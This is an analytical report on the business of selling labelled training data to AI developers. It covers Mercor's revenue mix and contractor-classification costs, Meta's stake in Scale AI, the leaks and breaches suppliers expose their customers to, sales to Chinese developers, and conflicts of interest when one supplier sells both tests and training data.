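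Mercor expects AI start-ups and large companies to provide more of its revenue than the developers of leading models by 2028, and more than two-thirds of the total by 2030. These customers provided about 9% in the first half of 2026, which at June's run rate is $180 million a year, compared with $1.8 billion from the model developers. Sales to them would have to grow tenfold in two years to match sales to the developers, even if the developers bought no more than they do now.

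Such customers also may not be more profitable. A single bank has less bargaining power than OpenAI, so it may pay more per hour of an expert's time. But Mercor builds a separate set of tests for every company, based on that company's own systems and rules. This takes people's time, and Mercor could hardly sell one bank's tests to another.

### What employee status would cost

Mercor would struggle to meet its forecasts if courts ruled that its contractors were employees. Contrary Research warns that the extra costs could eliminate its margin. At a run rate of $2 billion, Mercor pays contractors about $1.33 billion and keeps $667 million, so the extra costs would have to reach 50% of contractors' pay to eliminate the margin.

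Smaller increases would still reduce Mercor's margin. American employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and insurance, paid leave and overtime would add to that. If these added 20% to contractors' pay, they would cost $267 million a year and reduce the margin from 33% to 20%. Mercor would have to raise its prices by about 13% to make up for it.

A ruling in California would cover only some of Mercor's contractors, who work in more than 45 countries. More of them are in India than in the United States. If Californians received 15% of the pay, a 20% increase in the cost of employing them would come to $40 million, or 2% of revenue. Other states and countries might follow. The European Union has a directive that presumes platform workers to be employees, and Spain fined the delivery company Glovo €79 million for misclassifying its riders.

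Other kinds of platform have recently agreed to pay very different amounts to settle claims over past violations. In October 2026 the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $272.5 million, which California officials called the largest settlement of its kind in the state's history, according to Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit*. The payment is about 40% of what Mercor would keep in a year at June's rate. The same month WorkWhile, a much smaller company that supplies delivery drivers and other temporary workers, settled with San Francisco for $2.3 million, as Jiménez (2026) reports in *Gig firm WorkWhile to pay $2.3 million to settle San Francisco lawsuit*. WorkWhile also has to treat all its California workers as employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. A condition like that could matter more to a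 labelling supplier than the payment, because the supplier would have to stop keeping thousands of people waiting without pay.

Much annotation can move out of California, whereas Lyft needs drivers who are in the state. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, told Dzieza that suppliers could respond to regulation by recruiting where people will work for less. They could easily do this for a project like tagging Instagram videos. But a developer that wants rubrics on California tax law would still need people who know that law, most of whom live in the state.

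## What the market's structure means for model developers

About five AI developers buy most of the labelled data sold. Each uses several suppliers, and most large suppliers sell to several of these developers at once. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and younger developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to 茄子. Model developers provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $560 million of $614 million.

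If five developers each buy from four of the six largest suppliers, the average supplier works for more than three competing developers. Buying from several suppliers puts developers in a strong position to bargain, but it also means their suppliers know a good deal about rival developers.

### Why developers can push prices down

A supplier with revenue of $100 million, a gross margin of 33% and $25 million of fixed costs, such as permanent staff and offices, would make a profit of $8 million. If it lost a customer that brought in $25 million of that revenue, it would still have its fixed costs, as Appen did after Google left, and would make a small loss.

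| $ million | All customers stay | One leaves | One gets a 20% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 75 | 95 |
| Annotators' pay | 67 | 50.25 | 67 |
| Fixed costs | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Profit | 8 | −0.25 | 3 |

The supplier is better off giving the customer a 20% discount, or any discount below 33%, than losing the customer, at least until other customers ask for the same terms.

Foody has compared Mercor's dependence on a few customers to that of the chip designer Nvidia, which gets 61% of its revenue from four. The comparison flatters Mercor, whose customers have more alternatives than Nvidia's because, as Dzieza and Field point out, it is much easier to start selling data than to design new chips. A column in The Information says that data start-ups seem to lack any lasting defence against competitors. A new start-up can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue with a few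 contracts worth between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars each.

### Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work, and Jason Droege, Scale's head of strategy, replaced him. Wang is still Scale's chairman, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

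Leading developers were spending roughly $1 billion a year on labelled data at the time, so the $14.3 billion Meta spent would have paid for about 14 years of orders. Hiring Wang was probably a large part of what Meta wanted.

Scale's other customers now had to decide whether to keep sending their plans to a company almost half owned by Meta, a competitor. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* recounts that rival developers worried Meta could learn about their strategy and technology. Reuters reported on June 13 that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. According to Reuters, Google paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025.

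The money Meta might earn from Google's orders was minor. If Scale had made a 10% profit on $200 million of work, Meta's share would have been $9.8 million. A small shareholding had not driven competitors away either. Meta and Amazon both bought shares in Scale's 2024 funding round, according to Wikipedia's article on Scale AI, and Google remained a customer. But in 2025 Meta's stake became larger, and Scale's founder took charge of Meta's models, which compete with Google's.

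OpenAI's reasons were different. Bloomberg reported a few days later that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, but had started doing so months before the deal because it wanted more specialised data. The heads of Surge, Mercor and Handshake all say that Scale had quality problems before Meta invested. Their companies compete with Scale, but OpenAI's decision gives their claim some support, so Meta's investment probably doesn't explain all of the business Scale lost.

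Turing and Labelbox, like Handshake, quickly received many more orders. Developers could switch this fast because they already used more than one supplier.

Buying almost half of Scale, a large supplier, did not meet all of Meta's needs, and Meta kept buying from Scale's competitors. Mercor's project to tag Instagram videos for Meta was still running in November 2025, five months after the deal.

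About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff. Some customers came back. Droege said in September 2025 that Scale was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but did not say how much they were buying. Scale also told Dzieza and Field that its data business had grown every month since Meta invested. The business could still have been much smaller than before. If sales had halved in June and then grown by 5% a month, they would have needed more than a year to recover.

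Scale's revenue targets suggest a slow recovery. It reportedly expected $2 billion in 2025. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) gives Scale's 2026 target as more than $1 billion, which may not be much more than its 2024 revenue of $870 million.

Scale has increasingly turned to customers other than AI developers. In July 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, a former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointment as a move towards selling AI systems to large companies. Scale has since signed contracts with the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, and the law firm Simpson Thacher. In early December it laid off dozens of people from the team that works for AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, although it says it is still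 investing in that business. That week, 新浪财经 listed some of Scale's customers, and Meta was the only leading AI developer among them.

### What a supplier learns from its orders

Developers can hide their plans from annotators such as Katya more easily than from the suppliers that take their orders.

A supplier needs detailed information to do its job. A developer might order 5,000 insurance rubrics for delivery by the end of April and send examples in which its unreleased model misreads the rules on flood damage. The supplier then knows that the developer is working on insurance, where its model is weak, and roughly when the next round of training will start. If the developer doubles the order in May, the supplier can guess that the first batch helped.

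Orders for training environments can reveal even more. Developers want tasks that their model solves only occasionally, so the supplier may have to learn how often the model succeeds. Safety work can show a supplier which requests a future model will refuse.

A supplier can profit from such knowledge without passing on secrets. Once it has recruited several hundred insurance specialists for one developer, it can offer them to others. Foody writes that AI developers and ordinary companies share Mercor's network of experts, its evaluation methods and its training infrastructure, and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He is describing general experience rather than confidential orders, but the two are hard to separate. For example, a manager who has spent three months working out how to grade insurance claims for OpenAI will still know how to do it when working on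 a project for Google.

Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Scale has sued Mercor, alleging that Mercor hired a Scale employee who took clients with them. Mercor's new research department includes several researchers from OpenAI and other companies, according to 硅星人Pro.

Suppliers have a strong reason to be discreet, since a developer that suspects a leak can move its orders within weeks. The information also becomes less valuable once the new model is out and anyone can test it on insurance claims. But before then, a rival that heard about the order could start on its own insurance data a few months earlier.

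### Exposed documents and stolen data

A supplier can also expose its customers' plans by accident. Later in June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had left at least 85 documents about its customers' projects open to anyone with the link. The documents ran to thousands of pages and included instructions that Google had marked as confidential, material from a project for xAI, and the names and private email addresses of contractors. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing such documents publicly.

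Instructions for annotators are particularly useful to a competitor because they show what the developer considers a good answer. A competitor that read Google's guidelines could skip some of the pilots and corrections needed to write its own.

In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor's systems. 硅星人Pro reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that Mercor faced a class action. The damage is hard to judge from the size alone, because four terabytes could be a few thousand hours of video or an enormous number of rubrics.

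Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July. Dina writes that Mercor lost the work because of the breach. If the 5,000 people who tagged Instagram videos each worked 20 hours a week at $16 an hour, and Mercor kept a third of what Meta paid, Meta would have been paying about $2.4 million a week, or $125 million a year.

Mercor nevertheless reached a run rate of $2 billion in June. Other developers evidently increased their orders by more than Meta cut its own, so losing a large customer need not ruin a supplier while the market is growing this fast. Appen's sales, by contrast, were already falling when it lost Google's work.

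When several competing developers share a supplier, one breach can expose all of them. A developer that divides its material among more suppliers still faces the risk of a breach, but leaks become smaller and more frequent. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year. A developer with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing control of everything it has sent out. With ten suppliers that each hold a tenth of the material, the chance of at least one breach is about 40%, but the average loss is the same.

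### Whether bought data can keep a developer ahead

A developer that buys 10,000 excellent tax rubrics may have the best model for tax questions, but its rivals can order tax rubrics too. An exclusive contract prevents the supplier from reselling those rubrics, but the accountants who wrote them are generally still free to write different ones for someone else, perhaps through another supplier.

A large developer can catch up with a rival in one field fairly cheaply. A model-training team told 硅星人Pro that 10,000 to 100,000 good enough examples can make a model quite strong in some specialised fields. At $1,200 per rubric, that would cost between $12 million and $120 million. A large order might take ten weeks, and training on the data would take more time. Exclusive data therefore probably gives a developer a lead of several months rather than years. That lead may still be worth paying for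 if the developer can use it to sign long contracts with accounting firms.

Data from a developer's own users is harder to copy. Dzieza and Field report that people who write code with Cursor, an AI programming tool, produce the sort of data that developers pay for, and that OpenAI and xAI were interested in buying the company that makes Cursor. Anthropic also sends engineers into companies to study how people work there and to install its systems, which gives it experience that a rival can't buy from Mercor. According to 硅星人Pro, some financial firms agreed to let the engineers in because they feared that a competitor would do so first. But companies may forbid a developer to train on their records.

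Developers also differ in how well they choose what to buy. One Chinese team divided its model's work into a tree of more than 20 basic abilities and 80 to 90 specialised uses. Its researchers add data for one branch at a time, then test which abilities have improved. If every ability needed its own data for every use, there would be at least 1,600 combinations. Buying 1,000 tasks for each combination, at $1,000 a task, would cost $1.6 billion, more than a leading developer's entire data budget in 2025. A developer that knows which 200 combinations matter could spend $200 million and get most of the benefit.

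This knowledge comes from the developer's own experiments, and suppliers see only the resulting orders. Bought data alone therefore gives a developer little lasting advantage. Developers still have to buy it, because one that stopped would soon fall behind in fields where its rivals kept buying.

### Sales to Chinese developers

American suppliers also sell to Chinese developers. Forbes reported $500 million a year for the six largest of them, which is around 5% of the whole trade. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names Surge, Mercor, Turing and AfterQuery as companies that reportedly did such business. American suppliers' sales to Chinese developers include training environments, according to EconoTimes.

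Mercor's part in this appears to be small. Foody confirmed that it has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Even at June's run rate, that would be less than $20 million a year. If this figure and Forbes's are both right, other suppliers must receive almost all of the $500 million. But Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

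The founders of micro1 and Scale have criticised Mercor for these sales. Foody denies that Mercor helps Chinese companies copy the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, a supplier could strengthen a Chinese competitor by sending it experts and project managers who learned the work on American projects, even without giving it anyone else's files.

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants suppliers to choose between having the US government as a customer and selling to Chinese companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military. In November two committees of the House of Representatives recommended that Congress examine these sales. Scale welcomes this, and Fenkell (2026) writes on its behalf in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that the company doesn't sell data to Chinese developers and has turned down revenue as a result. He argues that training data contains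 both the knowledge of the experts who made it and the priorities of the developer that ordered it. The argument is sound, but it suits Scale, which sells to the US military and would benefit if its competitors had to give up one group of customers.

A ban would slow Chinese developers less than it would have a year earlier, because China now has its own suppliers. 硅星人Pro reports that UniPat, which was less than a year old, was in talks in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its founder, Li Kuan, used to train models and prepare training material for Alibaba's Qwen. UniPat has published a test with 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law, and another in which models carry out 106 tasks in 23 business programs. The Chinese industry developed about six months to a year after the American one, so a ban might delay Chinese developers by some months while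 local suppliers recruited enough experts. American suppliers would lose up to $500 million a year.

Alibaba would reportedly lead the investment in UniPat, with Tencent also taking part. Both train their own models. If the deal goes through, competitors such as ByteDance and DeepSeek would have to decide whether to buy data from a company partly owned by their rivals, much as Google did with Scale.

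### Suppliers that sell both tests and training data

Some suppliers also make the tests that show developers what their models can't do. Scale launched a product for this in April 2025. Its head of research, Bing Liu, told Dzieza and Field that Scale hopes developers will use its tests to find where their models lack data and then buy the missing data from Scale.

Mercor has a similar opportunity to sell both tests and the data for improving scores on them. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public tests, including the company's own APEX tests, with the jobs that Americans do. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions, including 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The map is useful to anyone who wants to know how little of the economy existing tests cover, and it also identifies fields in which Mercor could sell new tests.

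It makes sense for one company to both test models and sell training data, because a doctor who notices that a model gives the wrong dose is well qualified to write the training example that corrects it. But a supplier earns more if its tests find many weaknesses, and it can make its data look better than it is by making the data resemble the test.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a supplier's legal test. The developer buys rubrics from the same supplier, and the score rises to 60%. On another supplier's legal test, the score rises only from 40% to 45%. Most of the improvement on the first test probably came from learning what this supplier's lawyers prefer in an answer, such as a certain structure or list of warnings. A developer that looked only at the first test would think the data was four times as effective as it was.

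Public rankings make the problem worse, because a developer that doesn't buy the supplier's data may rank below one that does, even if its model is just as good. 硅星人Pro reports claims that some companies in China go further and buy test questions to raise their scores.

Governments use suppliers' tests too. In February 2025 Scale became an outside evaluator of AI models for the US AI Safety Institute. Four months later, a developer whose models Scale might evaluate bought almost half of the company.

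A developer can protect itself fairly cheaply by writing a private test, or by buying the test and the training data from separate suppliers that don't see each other's work. Either approach stops a supplier from grading its own product, but it won't catch every problem, since the same lawyers may work for both suppliers.

### Smaller developers and open models

An order for 10,000 rubrics costs $12 million whether the buyer is large or small. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on data, this is 1.2% of its data budget. A start-up with a total budget of $50 million would spend almost a quarter of it to improve its model in one field.

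Smaller developers can save money by buying non-exclusive data, which costs perhaps a quarter or a fifth as much as exclusive data. They can also place small orders, although at $1,200 per rubric, $300,000 buys only 250. Suppliers have less reason to assign their best experts and managers to these customers, because losing one large developer would hurt far more than losing several small ones.

If the developer of an open model, which anyone can download, pays for tax rubrics and publishes the improved model, every bank that uses it benefits without sharing the cost. Competitors can also train their own models on its answers. Open-model developers should therefore rarely pay extra for exclusivity, because publishing the model gives away much of the advantage.

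Open models make labelled data more affordable for companies that only want to adapt a model to their own work. Foody writes that adapting a model takes a fraction of the resources a leading developer needs.

Mercor's plan to sell more to such companies puts it in competition with its biggest customers. A bank that trains an open model with Mercor's help may stop paying OpenAI or Anthropic for theirs. The leading developers have paid for much of Mercor's growth, including the recruitment of experts who now help other companies do without those developers' models. The developers may accept this while that part of Mercor's business is small, but it gives them another reason to keep some work away from Mercor.

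### How developers can limit the risks

Using several suppliers is the most practical protection against losing one. Google could leave Scale, and Meta could suspend Mercor, because other companies were ready to do the work. Keeping a second supplier costs relatively little. If a developer spends $100 million a year on programming data and gives a fifth of the work to a second supplier that charges 10% more, it pays at most $2 million extra a year to have a replacement that already knows its guidelines.

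At some developers, such as Anthropic, individual teams or researchers often make their own contracts with data suppliers, while at OpenAI a central data team manages suppliers, according to The Information. Separate contracts make it less likely that one supplier will see all of a developer's plans. A central team can more easily track what each supplier knows, negotiate discounts and stop all work with a supplier after a breach.

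The most sensitive work is better done in-house, even where a supplier would be cheaper. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* predicts that developers will keep work on new abilities, safety rules and unreleased models inside the company or under strict controls, and continue to buy simpler or more irregular work from suppliers. Private tests and experimental results belong in the first group because they require far fewer people than training data does and would reveal more to a competitor.

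Exclusivity is worth its price mainly when rivals are unlikely to think of ordering the same data soon. A developer could also ask for exclusivity for six months instead of permanently. The supplier should accept a lower price for this, because it could sell the data to others afterwards. The developer would lose little if rivals were going to catch up by then anyway.

Buying a supplier is the hardest option to justify. The developer can keep its orders secret from other companies, but it is likely to lose the customers who helped pay for the supplier's experts and software. Meta paid $14.3 billion for non-voting shares in one supplier and still needed another, Mercor. A developer that wants full control over its data can instead hire annotators itself, as Tesla and xAI do.
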